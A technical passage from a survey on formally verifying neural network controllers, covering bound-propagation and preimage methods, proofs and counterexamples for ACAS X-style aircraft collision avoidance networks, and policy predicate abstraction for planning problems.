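Setting δ = 1 forces h₂ = z, and setting δ = 0 forces h₂ = 0. The solver minimizes d subject to these constraints and finds a minimum of 3, which is positive.

Both kinds of solver are exact, but n neurons that can each be on or off give up to 2ⁿ combinations. The survey by Marzari and colleagues cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that deciding such questions is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. The problem is this hard because ReLU neurons can imitate the "and", "or" and "not" of a logical formula, so a fast method for networks would also quickly decide whether any given formula can be made true.

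### Bounds and splitting

Interval arithmetic takes much less computation. It calculates the lowest and highest value of each neuron separately and combines them. In the upper half, h₁ lies between 0 and 8 and h₂ between 0 and 4, so d lies between 0 − 4 + 3 = −1 and 8 − 0 + 3 = 11. This is inconclusive because the interval contains both negative and positive values. Interval arithmetic ignores the connection between the neurons, so the interval can include values that d never takes. Here, d = −1 would need both h₁ = 0, which requires x = 0, and h₂ = 4, which requires x = 4.

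Splitting the box at x = 2 restores enough of it:

| Box | h₁ | h₂ | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 4, 0 ≤ y ≤ 4 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 4 | −1 to 11 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, 0 ≤ y ≤ 4 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 9 |
| 2 ≤ x ≤ 4, 0 ≤ y ≤ 4 | 2 to 8 | 0 to 4 | 1 to 11 |

The difference is positive in both halves, so the network always picks left. Splitting at y = 2 would have left the lower half inconclusive, because the computed lower bound on d there would still be −1. Bounding a box, splitting it if the result is inconclusive, and repeating is called *branch and bound*.

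Linear bounds settle the same box without a split. Adding the last two mixed-integer constraints gives 2h₂ ≤ z + 4, and therefore h₂ ≤ (x − y)/2 + 2. This holds whichever way the neuron is switched. It follows that

d ≥ (x + y) − (x − y)/2 − 2 + 3 = x/2 + 3y/2 + 1,

which is at least 1 in the upper half. The bound keeps x and y as variables, so it doesn't combine values from different states as interval arithmetic does. In general, if z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

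αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. Modern verifiers pass such bounds backwards through the layers, from the output to the input. In the survey's runtime comparison on reinforcement learning policies, tools of this kind consistently beat exact solvers as the number of properties grew.

Tighter bounds can't assign a single action to a box in which the network picks different actions at different states. Branch and bound splits such boxes down to a minimum size, then leaves them undecided. For a block graph, the safe choice is to give an undecided box the edges of every action that the verifier couldn't rule out. Smaller boxes leave less of the space undecided, but their number grows quickly. If the boundary between two regions is a smooth surface in a d-dimensional state space, halving the boxes' side length multiplies the number of boxes along it by about 2^(d−1).

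### Exact maps of action regions

The *preimage* of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that a function maps to those outputs. An action's region is therefore the preimage of the outputs in which that action has the highest score.

Matoba and Fleuret (2020) computed preimages exactly for aircraft collision avoidance networks. The approach divides the inputs into pieces on which the network is linear, one for each possible combination of neurons that are on and off. The example network has three such pieces:

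- When −x ≤ y ≤ x, both neurons are on and d = 2y + 3, so the network picks left if y ≥ −1.5.
- When y > x, only h₁ is on and d = x + y + 3, so the network always picks left.
- When y < −x, only h₂ is on and d = y − x + 3, so the network picks left if y ≥ x − 3.

Together, these give the exact region where the network picks left, which covers 23.125 of the 32 units of area. Its lower boundary rises from (0, −3) to (1.5, −1.5), then runs horizontally to (4, −1.5).

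An exact map has no error in either direction, so it supports both "the network always picks left inside this region" and "it never picks left outside it". However, exact maps are slow to compute. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried the exact method on a network that assigns a vehicle to one of four parking lots, with two inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons. Each of the four regions took more than 50 minutes, although none needed more than 20 polytopes (shapes with flat sides).

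Enumerating a region takes a lot of computation because the problem itself is hard. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues point out that, once the inputs are rounded to machine precision, enumerating a region also lets one count its points. Counting them is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. No fast deterministic algorithm can even approximate the count within a constant factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. These results concern the worst case, but they explain why practical methods either leave out part of the region or give up certainty.

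### Outer and inner bounds

An *outer bound* on the region for left contains the whole region and possibly some other states, so the network never picks left outside the bound. An *inner bound* contains only states from the region but may miss some, so the network always picks left inside the bound.

In a block graph, an outer bound can replace the full region because it only adds edges, but an inner bound can't because it may omit some. Outer bounds for all the other actions also give an inner bound for the action "left", because the network must pick left in any state outside all of those bounds.

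*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, which calculates outer bounds on the region. It takes a direction in the input space and calculates how far the region could extend that way, which gives a straight line (or a plane, in more dimensions) that the region cannot cross. The lines or planes from several directions together enclose the region. INVPROP also uses the condition on the output to tighten the bounds on neurons in earlier layers, and repeats this several times because tightening one bound can help tighten others.

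An enclosure made this way is convex, so it has no dents. The region for left in the example has a dent at (1.5, −1.5), so even the smallest convex enclosure has an area of 25, about 8% larger than the region. Kotha and colleagues deal with this by splitting the input space and enclosing each part of the region separately.

PREMAP calculates both kinds of bound. It takes a linear lower bound on d and keeps the states where this bound is at least 0, which gives an inner bound. A linear upper bound on d gives an outer bound in the same way. Over the whole space of the example, the sum z for each neuron ranges from −4 to 8. With α = 1, the bounds are

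(x + 5y + 1)/3 ≤ d ≤ (5y − x + 17)/3.

Splitting the space at y = 0 and recalculating the bounds in each half improves the map:

| | Always left | Never left | Undecided share of the space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | y ≥ −(x + 1)/5 | y < (x − 17)/5 | 30% |
| After the split | y ≥ −1.5 | y < (x − 10)/3 | 15% |

The inner bound covers 80% of the true region before the split and 95% after it. With α = 0, it would cover only 43% before the split.

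PREMAP chooses α and its splits to improve the volume of the bound. Ordinary verifiers focus on the single worst state, which is less useful for mapping which states lead to each action. PREMAP estimates volumes by sampling, but uses the estimates only to guide the search, so a poor one can waste time but can't make a bound wrong. It can split on an input, as here, or on whether a neuron is on or off. Zhang and colleagues found that splitting on inputs works well when there are few of them, as in many reinforcement learning tasks, while image networks need splits on neurons.

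In the parking task, PREMAP took 1.0 to 1.4 seconds per bound. Its inner bounds covered 92% to 96% of each region, and its outer bounds were 6% to 10% too large. INVPROP's outer bounds were slightly tighter (4% to 8% too large) and took about 0.8 to 0.9 seconds.

### Sampling with a stated error

ε-ProVe, the method of Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, replaces proven bounds with random samples. It draws n states from a box and calculates d for each. If all the values are at least 0, it assigns the box to left. If they are all negative, it rules left out, and if the signs are mixed, it splits the box in half and tries again.

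The guarantee holds because, if the network picks left in less than a fraction R of the box, the chance that n independent samples all give left is below Rⁿ. For R = 0.995, 1,379 samples bring this chance below 0.1%. A map with many boxes needs more samples per box, because each box adds another chance of a mistake. About 3,250 per box are enough for up to 10,000 boxes, and the experiments used 3,500.

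The result shows, with 99.9% confidence, that the network picks left in at least 99.5% of each box assigned to left. This is weaker than an inner bound. In the example's box where y is between −1.504 and 4, the network picks right in a thin strip along the lower edge. The strip makes up about 0.05% of the area, and 3,500 samples would miss it about one time in five. If they did, a block graph built from this result would lack the edges for right. The error is also measured as a share of volume rather than time, so an agent could spend much of its run in that strip.

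For two small networks with two inputs each, ε-ProVe estimated that the required property held in 78.5% and 43.7% of the input space. The exact figures were 79.1% and 44.5%. Each estimate took less than half a second, compared with more than three hours for the exact count.

RF-ProVe, from Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, aims to describe a region with fewer boxes:

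1. It labels 20,000 random states according to whether the network picks the action in question.
2. It trains many shallow decision trees on them. Each tree divides the space into boxes.
3. It takes the boxes in which every labelled state has the right action. If a box contains too few labelled states for the guarantee, it draws new ones and discards the box if any of them fails.
4. It collects boxes from one tree after another until they cover enough of the region.

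The new samples matter because a box with few states can look pure by chance. Without them, the error on a simulated moon landing was 3.5% instead of 0.3%. The guarantee is less convincing for boxes that get no new samples, because the evidence for those boxes is the same states the trees used to pick them.

### How the methods compare

The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares four methods using experiments from the RF-ProVe paper. The vertical collision avoidance system (VCAS) advises a pilot whether to climb or descend. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, in LunarLander it lands on the moon, and in Dubins rejoin an aircraft returns to formation with another. Coverage is the share of the region that a method found, and error is the share of its answer that lies outside the region.

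| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| LunarLander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
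| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

The survey calls the covered region the "unsafe preimage", but the RF-ProVe paper defines each region as the states where a particular action scores highest, so a state in one of these regions is not necessarily dangerous. In Dubins rejoin, where the network makes two choices at once, each region is the set of states where it picks a particular pair.

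The methods stopped once they reached a target coverage, which was 90% for VCAS and Dubins rejoin and 75% for CartPole and LunarLander. Time and number of pieces are therefore more informative than coverage for comparing them. Some methods missed the target in Dubins rejoin, but not in the other tasks, and ε-ProVe had memory problems there. RF-ProVe needed no more pieces than any other method in each task, but ε-ProVe was faster on CartPole and LunarLander. The coverage figures are estimates from 10,000 samples, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point could be due to chance.

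These problems are also small. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), which presents an earlier version of PREMAP, reports that the VCAS networks have a single hidden layer of 21 neurons. Its experiment fixed the other aircraft's climb rate at one value, so its map does not apply to other rates. The exact method could not handle the networks for the other three tasks.

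The zeros in the error column matter most for a safety proof. PREMAP's pieces are true inner bounds (apart from floating-point rounding errors), so a verifier can treat each one as a single-action block. The verifier still has to allow for several actions in the rest of the space.

### From actions to runs

Even a perfect map of the action regions does not show what the actions do, a limitation shared by any check of single decisions. Suppose that the agent in the example starts at x = 0, y = 0, that x never changes, and that states with y < −3 are unsafe. With the same map, whether the agent stays safe depends on the effect of left. If left raises y by 1 up to a maximum of 4, the agent climbs to y = 4 and stays there. If left lowers y by 1, the network picks left at 0, −1, −2 and −3, and the agent reaches the unsafe state y = −4.

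*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) accounts for motion by combining bounds on the network's outputs with a separate analysis of how the aircraft move. Kotha and colleagues instead merge the policy and the motion into one larger network and calculate a preimage of the unsafe states. They tested this on a simple object whose acceleration the policy controls, to find all states that lead into an obstacle after one to ten steps. INVPROP's outer bound had 1.46 times the volume of the true set, compared with 4,021 times for an earlier tool. An agent that starts outside the bounds for all ten steps will not be in the obstacle at any of those steps, but it could still enter the obstacle at the eleventh.

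## Aircraft collision avoidance with several possible advisories per cell

To prove whole runs safe, a verifier has to combine a map of the network's actions with a model of the motion. Researchers have done this for aircraft collision avoidance, in one case with 74 million cells. Some of these cells lie across a boundary between actions, so the verifier has to follow several actions from the same cell. Another approach changes the controller so that each cell has only one action.

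### The table behind the networks

A collision avoidance system issues an instruction, called an *advisory*, when two aircraft come too close. The aircraft that receives the advisory is the *ownship* and the other is the *intruder*. ACAS X is a family of such systems. ACAS Xa, for large crewed aircraft, advises pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, also advises turns.

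*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how ACAS X picks an advisory. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process and place a grid over the states. Working backwards from a possible collision, they compute a score for each advisory at each grid point. Collisions carry a large penalty, while issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a smaller one. In flight, the system interpolates between the stored scores, weights them by how likely each state is given the sensor readings, and issues the advisory with the best weighted score.

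| | Vertical advisories | Horizontal advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | altitude difference, vertical rate of each aircraft | distance, bearing, relative heading, speed of each aircraft |
| τ | seconds until horizontal separation is lost | seconds until vertical separation is lost |
| Memory | previous advisory | previous advisory |

A near mid-air collision (from here on, a collision) occurs when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

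The state includes the previous advisory because the penalty for a reversal depends on it. Two encounters with identical positions and speeds can therefore receive different advisories. In a block graph, each cell is a box of encounter geometries labelled with a previous advisory, and each edge leads to cells labelled with the advisory just issued. Without these labels, a verifier would have to allow every advisory the system could issue in that box after any previous advisory.

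The tables are too large for most aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizontal ACAS Xu table still exceeds 2 gigabytes after being shrunk by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen cut the storage by a factor of 1,000 by training neural networks to approximate the scores (*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2018).

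Three sets of networks matter here:

- The *ACAS Xu prototype networks* approximate an early version of the ACAS Xu table. There are 45 of them, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each has six layers of 50 neurons.
- *HorizontalCAS* is an open-source imitation of the horizontal logic with 40 smaller networks and five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.
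- *VerticalCAS* imitates the vertical logic with nine networks, one per previous advisory, and nine advisories.

All three are research prototypes, so a proof about these networks does not verify the certified system. Manufacturers of the standardized ACAS X systems install the table, and Katz, Moss and colleagues expect that certifying systems with neural networks will require new regulatory processes. The open-source versions cover much less than the standard. HorizontalCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full standard would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for one HorizontalCAS network.

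The 45 prototype networks are also a standard test for tools that verify single decisions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes 186 single-decision problems based on these networks.

### Following every possible advisory

Julian and Kochenderfer verified HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS by searching forwards through cells. They first ran a network verifier called ReluVal on each cell to find every advisory that the network might issue there. The search then works as follows:

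1. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin. These are the cells with the largest value of τ.
2. For each marked cell and each advisory possible in it, calculate a region that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later.
3. Mark all the cells that overlap these regions, in place of the old ones. Add the cells at the edge of the sensing range, since an intruder can also appear late.
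4. Stop if a collision cell is marked, because the proof has failed. Stop with a proof if the marked cells are the same as one second earlier. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Take a VerticalCAS cell in which the intruder flies level, 200 to 210 feet above the ownship, and the ownship is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. If v is the ownship's vertical rate, u its acceleration and h the altitude difference, then after one second

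h′ = h − v − u/2 and v′ = v + u.

With the accelerations that Julian and Kochenderfer assumed in their basic case, three advisories lead to these ranges:

| Advisory | Acceleration (ft/s²) | Altitude difference (ft) | Vertical rate (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −3 to 3 | 196.5 to 211.5 | −3 to 5 |
| Descend | −12.2 | 204.1 to 216.1 | −12.2 to −10.2 |
| Climb | 12.2 | 191.9 to 203.9 | 12.2 to 14.2 |

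The ranges can be tightened because 2h′ + v′ equals 2h − v, whatever the acceleration. In this cell, 2h − v lies between 398 and 420. This rules out, for example, an altitude difference of 196.5 feet together with a vertical rate of −3, which would make 2h′ + v′ equal to 390.

Suppose the network advises descending in most of a cell and climbing in one small corner. The verifier must follow both advisories, although they lead to separate ranges of vertical rate. If it followed only the advisory to descend, the graph would lack the edges for climbing, and the search could report a proof of safety even though an encounter that passed through the corner could end in a collision.

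Keeping both advisories is sound but can cause false alarms, as it did for the block {4, 6} in the ten-state system. The search may find a path that alternates between climbing and descending until the aircraft collide, even if no real encounter follows that path.

### What the forward search proved

For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer used 653,600 cells, with smaller ones where the aircraft were close in altitude. ReluVal needed 5.5 hours of processor time to find the possible advisories. The intruder always flew level, and the networks did not receive its vertical rate as an input.

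In the basic case, the aircraft were at least 390 feet apart vertically when horizontal separation was lost. The search continued beyond this point because the intruder might fly alongside the ownship at the same speed. The set of marked cells stopped changing 29 seconds later, which proved that no collision could ever occur under these assumptions. The proof still held when the acceleration could differ from the assumed values by up to 5 ft/s², although the guaranteed vertical separation fell from 390 to 101 feet. At 6 ft/s², it fell to 12 feet and the proof failed.

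These limits are narrower than those in the model used to create the score table, which let the ownship accelerate at up to 10.7 ft/s² in either direction while clear of conflict. The table's designers could accept an unlikely collision in return for fewer alerts, but the search counts any possible collision as a failure.

To model a pilot's delay in responding, the verifier had to label each cell with the last several advisories instead of just one. With delays of up to three seconds, the search reached many collision cells. The network would advise descending while the pilot was still following an older advisory to climb, then reverse its advice once the ownship had passed the intruder. Adding a rule against a second reversal made the proof succeed.

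HorizontalCAS took far more computation. Finding the advisories for its 74.1 million cells took 227 hours of processor time. The ownship flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. If the ownship turned exactly as advised and the intruder flew straight, the aircraft were at least 1,046 feet apart each time the search checked, which was once a second. This margin also covers the time between checks, when the distance can fall by at most about 193 feet, to 853, because the aircraft approach each other at no more than 385 feet per second.

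This proof failed when the turn rates were relaxed even slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained new networks that issued alerts more readily, and proved them safe when turn rates could differ by 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed. They also could not prove it with position errors of up to 5%, because many cells then allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn after every previous advisory.

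### Smaller cells near the boundaries

Julian and Kochenderfer chose their grids by hand. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian, Strong and Kochenderfer instead based the cells on the network's decision boundaries. As in branch and bound, their algorithm starts with one cell covering the whole input space and splits any cell in which a verifier finds more than one possible advisory, down to a minimum size.

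To avoid most of the work, the algorithm runs the network at the corners of a cell before calling the verifier. If the network gives different advisories at different corners, the cell must be split, so the algorithm splits it without calling the verifier, and only along the dimensions in which neighbouring corners differ. If the corners all give the same advisory, the algorithm still calls the verifier, because the network could give another advisory inside the cell.

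For VerticalCAS networks that also receive the intruder's vertical rate, the shortcut reduced the time to 656 seconds, compared with 2,500 seconds when every split divided all dimensions and an estimated 16,000 seconds for a uniform grid of the smallest cells. The shortcut is impractical for networks with many inputs, such as those that process images, because a cell in d dimensions has 2^d corners.

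The result is called an over-approximated policy. It assigns each cell a set of advisories that includes the real advisory for every state in the cell.

### From possible advisories to a probability

A forward search treats a one-in-a-billion collision the same as a certain one. Katz, Julian, Strong and Kochenderfer instead calculated an upper bound on the probability of collision from each cell. Let A(c) be the set of advisories possible in cell c. Each advisory has several outcomes, such as a gentle or a strong acceleration, and outcome i has probability pᵢ and can lead to any cell in the set Cᵢ. The bound is

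P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ × (max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′)).

Collision cells have the value 1. The calculation uses the worst case for both the choice of advisory and the choice of cell that each outcome leads to.

Suppose a cell allows descending and climbing, and each has three outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The worst cells that these outcomes can reach have bounds of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10 for descending, and 0.04, 0.05 and 0.02 for climbing. Weighting the bounds by the probabilities gives totals of 0.031 for descending and 0.039 for climbing, so the cell gets the larger value, 0.039. This value is valid for every state in the cell, unlike an average over the cell.

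The bound can be far too high if cells are large. At each step, the calculation allows for the aircraft being anywhere in the cell it reaches, including the point nearest the intruder. With cells 10 feet high, this could remove nearly 10 feet of separation every second, or almost 400 feet over 40 seconds. The algorithm therefore also splits a cell during the calculation if the bounds differ greatly between the cells that one outcome can reach, or between the advisories possible in the cell.

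The following results are for a simplified case in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second and horizontal separation will be lost in 40 seconds:

| Where the algorithm splits cells | Cells | Time (seconds) | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where advisories differ | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Also where bounds of reachable cells differ by over 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
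| Same, over 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| Same, over 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| Also where bounds of possible advisories differ by over 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

A detailed map of the network's actions gave no useful bound by itself. Nearly all the improvement came from splitting cells according to where they lead, including cells with only one advisory. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million of them.

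The calculation for the full model took about 10 days on nine processor cores. It proved that the probability of collision is below 0.0605 from any state 40 seconds before horizontal separation is lost. The bound is 0.0473 when both aircraft start in level flight. The highest bound was for a cell in which both aircraft were descending fast, with the intruder about 660 feet below.

The model of the motion is partly pessimistic. Each second, the ownship responds to the previous advisory instead of the current one, and the ownship accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time once an advisory has called for a manoeuvre. But the model allows only three accelerations for each aircraft, and the intruder picks one at random without regard to the ownship, so the guarantee does not cover an intruder that manoeuvres to cause a collision. The bounds were close to simulation results and slightly above estimates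 for the original score table. The calculation also revealed a programming error in how the networks were produced.

### Rounding the state and searching backwards

The rounding that Bak and Tran added to the controller avoids cells with several advisories. The controller rounds the relative position, headings and speeds, so the network receives the same input for all states that round to the same values. For a given previous advisory and τ, each rounding cell therefore has exactly one advisory, and running the network once is enough to find it. This works for networks of any size or type, but a resulting proof applies only to the controller with rounding.

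They used the 45 ACAS Xu prototype networks and searched backwards from collisions. The first attempt rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. This divided the collision states into 1,267,200 sets, counting the five possible last advisories and whether or not the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other. For each set, the algorithm does the following:

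1. It calculates exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier if the ownship followed the last advisory.
2. It divides these earlier states into rounding cells and runs the network on each. Since it doesn't know the advisory before that, it tries all five possibilities.
3. It keeps the cells in which the network really would have issued the advisory that the ownship followed.
4. It repeats this from the remaining states until none are left, or until it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range.

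If the search reaches such a distant state, it has found a collision that can occur in the rounded system. Step 1 is exact because the equations of motion are linear for a fixed turn rate, so the search does not add states that the aircraft could not have been in. But the original controller may behave differently, so Bak and Tran replayed each encounter without rounding. They reduced the rounding and searched again if the aircraft missed each other in the replay.

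This usually found a real collision of the original networks in under a minute. In one case, a fast intruder came into range of a slow ownship, which turned at once but was still hit. In a more troubling case, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into the path. In a third, the network switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction but are very different inputs to the network, and Bak and Tran suspect that this caused the collision.

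Random simulations would have missed many of these cases. On average, 17 of every 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude ended in collision, compared with 0.07 when altitude changed. In 150 million simulations with changing altitude, no collision involved an ownship flying faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964.

### Favourable assumptions

Besides perfect sensors and a straight-flying intruder, Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder keeps a constant speed and that the ownship follows each advisory immediately and exactly. The collisions are more convincing because the networks failed even in these easy conditions, but a safety proof under the same assumptions does not cover an intruder that turns or a pilot who responds late.

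Bak and Tran did obtain such a proof for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, using finer rounding. It took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million sets of collision states. But it checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft approaching head-on at 2,000 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks. They note that established techniques can extend the analysis to cover the time between checks.

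The backward search tested the networks, not the score table they approximate, so it does not show how many of the collisions come from the compression and how many would also have occurred with the table.

### Why one system is safe and the other is not

| Work | Networks | Intruder | Ownship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer | VerticalCAS | level flight | acceleration within 5 ft/s² of the assumed values | no collision, for unlimited time |
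| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS | straight, 185 ft/s | 200 ft/s, exact turns | no collision, for unlimited time |
| Katz, Julian, Strong and Kochenderfer | VerticalCAS with intruder's vertical rate | random vertical acceleration | late and sometimes wrong response | collision probability below 0.0605 |
| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu prototype | straight, 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 100 to 1,200 ft/s, exact turns | real collisions |
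| Bak and Tran | ACAS Xu prototype with rounding | straight, 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, exact turns | no collision at the one-second checks |

The HorizontalCAS proof is compatible with the ACAS Xu collisions because they concern different networks and speeds, of which the speeds seem to matter more. When Bak and Tran restricted their larger networks to the HorizontalCAS speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, they could prove the rounded system safe. Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, a combination that HorizontalCAS excludes by fixing the speeds.

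The restricted proof took 61 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, or about two hours of processor time, compared with 227 hours for HorizontalCAS. The comparison is not quite fair, because the slower method verified networks without rounding. A forward search can also allow for delayed responses and inexact turns, which Bak and Tran's analysis leaves out. But a failed forward search doesn't show whether a collision is real.

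*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from rules already known to keep the aircraft apart indefinitely and checks whether the VerticalCAS networks always obey them, instead of following encounters through cells. This separates the analysis of the network from that of the motion. However, a broken rule does not necessarily lead to a collision, since the advisory might still be safe or the encounter might never occur.

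### Rounding as part of the design

Bak and Tran suggest that rounding could help with certification, since a controller that rounds its inputs behaves like a large lookup table. Christensen and colleagues built such a system in 2026 for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran each network at every grid point and stored a correction wherever its output differed from the original table. The system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point, uses the stored correction if there is one, and otherwise runs the network.

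The networks were right at an average of 99.65% of grid points for HorizontalCAS and 97.77% for VerticalCAS. With the corrections, the complete systems took up 4.8 and 223 mebibytes and matched the original table at every grid point. In an earlier design from 2021, Damour and colleagues compared the network with the table over whole boxes of states and stored the table's entries for any box where a verifier could not confirm that the two agreed.

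This guarantees that the corrected network agrees with the table but not that it avoids collisions, because it will reproduce any table advisories that lead to one. Rounding can also change the outcome between grid points, where the original system would have interpolated. To prove that such a system avoids collisions, a verifier would still have to follow its advisories through the motion of both aircraft. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) keeps some of the restrictions that earlier studies placed on that motion, holding the ownship's speed constant and setting the intruder's vertical rate to zero.

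## Predicate abstraction of neural policies in planning problems

The aircraft verifiers divided continuous spaces into boxes. Planning problems, such as stacking toy blocks or delivering packages, usually have whole numbers as state variables, so the number of states is finite but often too large to list. For these problems, Vinzent and colleagues introduced *policy predicate abstraction* in 2022, which groups states by which statements in a list are true of them. Later versions choose the statements automatically and bound the probability of failure.

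### Blocks defined by true-or-false statements

A state assigns each variable an integer within fixed limits. The environment model consists of *operators*, each with an action label, a condition for using it and a rule for changing the variables. In the ten-state system, one operator has the label "up", the condition x ≤ 7 and the rule x′ = x + 2. Several operators can share a label, so the model can represent an action that may fail. For example, one operator moves an object and another leaves it where it is.

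The statements, or predicates, are linear constraints such as x ≥ 6 or x ≤ y, and states with the same true predicates share a block. For example, the predicates x ≥ 6, x ≥ 7 and x ≥ 9 divide the ten states into {0–5}, {6}, {7, 8} and {9}. n predicates can create up to 2ⁿ blocks, although some combinations of true and false predicates are impossible, such as x ≥ 7 being true while x ≥ 6 is false.

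The block graph has an edge labelled a from block B to block C if there is a state s in B for which

- s meets the condition of an operator labelled a,
- that operator takes s to a state in C, and
- π(s) = a.

Ordinary predicate abstraction, which dates from 1997, uses only the first two conditions and therefore covers every available action. The third condition restricts the graph to the closed loop, so the earlier induction argument applies.

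All three conditions must hold for the same state. This prevents false alarms like the earlier one in the block {4, 6}, where the environment allows a move up from 6 but the policy chooses that move only at 4.

### Testing whether an edge exists

To illustrate the test, Vinzent and colleagues use two variables x and y from 0 to 5, the predicate x ≥ y, and an action that is available when x ≥ y and lowers x by 1. To find out whether the environment allows a move from the block with x ≥ y to the block with x < y, a solver looks for whole numbers that satisfy

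x ≥ y, x′ = x − 1, x′ < y.

It finds x = y = 1, so the move is possible.

Now suppose a policy gives this action the score x − y and its only alternative, waiting, the score 0.5. The solver must also satisfy x − y > 0.5. But x′ < y means x − y < 1, and no two whole numbers differ by more than 0.5 but less than 1. The policy never makes this move, so the graph has no edge.

For a neural policy, the solver receives the whole network as constraints, with one if-then-else choice per hidden neuron. Each query covers a single decision, so it needs only one copy of the network, but building the graph can take very many queries. With Z3, a general-purpose solver, the method failed on nearly all the test problems.

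The published constraints require the chosen action to score strictly higher than every other action. If two actions tied for the highest score in some state, the test would find neither, although the running agent would pick one, so the graph could lack an edge. Exact ties are unlikely in a trained network, but a strict proof has to rule them out or include both actions.

### Cheaper tests that keep the proof valid

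The verifier can avoid many slow queries by first testing conditions that every edge must meet. For instance, if the environment rules out a move, it doesn't need to analyze the network.

The most useful shortcut is to let the state variables take any real values instead of only whole numbers. Marabou, a solver built for ReLU networks, can then answer the query. In the example, x = 1.75 and y = 1 now pass the test because their difference is 0.75, so the relaxed test allows an edge that the exact test rules out. The relaxed test never rules out an edge that the exact test allows, since every whole-number solution is also a real-number solution.

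If the relaxed test finds no solution, the edge does not exist. If it finds a fractional solution, the verifier can use branch and bound to get the exact graph. For example, if x is between 1 and 2, the verifier splits the problem into x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2 and runs Marabou on each part. It continues splitting until it finds a whole-number solution or has ruled out every branch.

The verifier can also skip the exact test and keep the edge. This only adds edges, so a proof of safety is still valid, but a nonexistent state such as x = 1.75 may cause a false alarm. In the experiments, branch and bound took only slightly longer than this shortcut.

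### Four planning problems

Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on four problems:

| Problem | Unsafe states | Start states |
|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | the car has hit a wall | 1,000 chosen at random |
| Blocksworld, 6 or 8 toy blocks | every toy block is on the table | 202 or 4,139 |
| 8-puzzle | a certain tile is in a certain position | 4,900 |
| Transport | the truck crosses a bridge with more than one package | over 11.7 million |

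In Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, a move may fail, which raises the cost of moving that block or tile. Some policies took these costs into account and others ignored them. For each version of a problem, Vinzent and colleagues trained three networks, each with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Every verification run had limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

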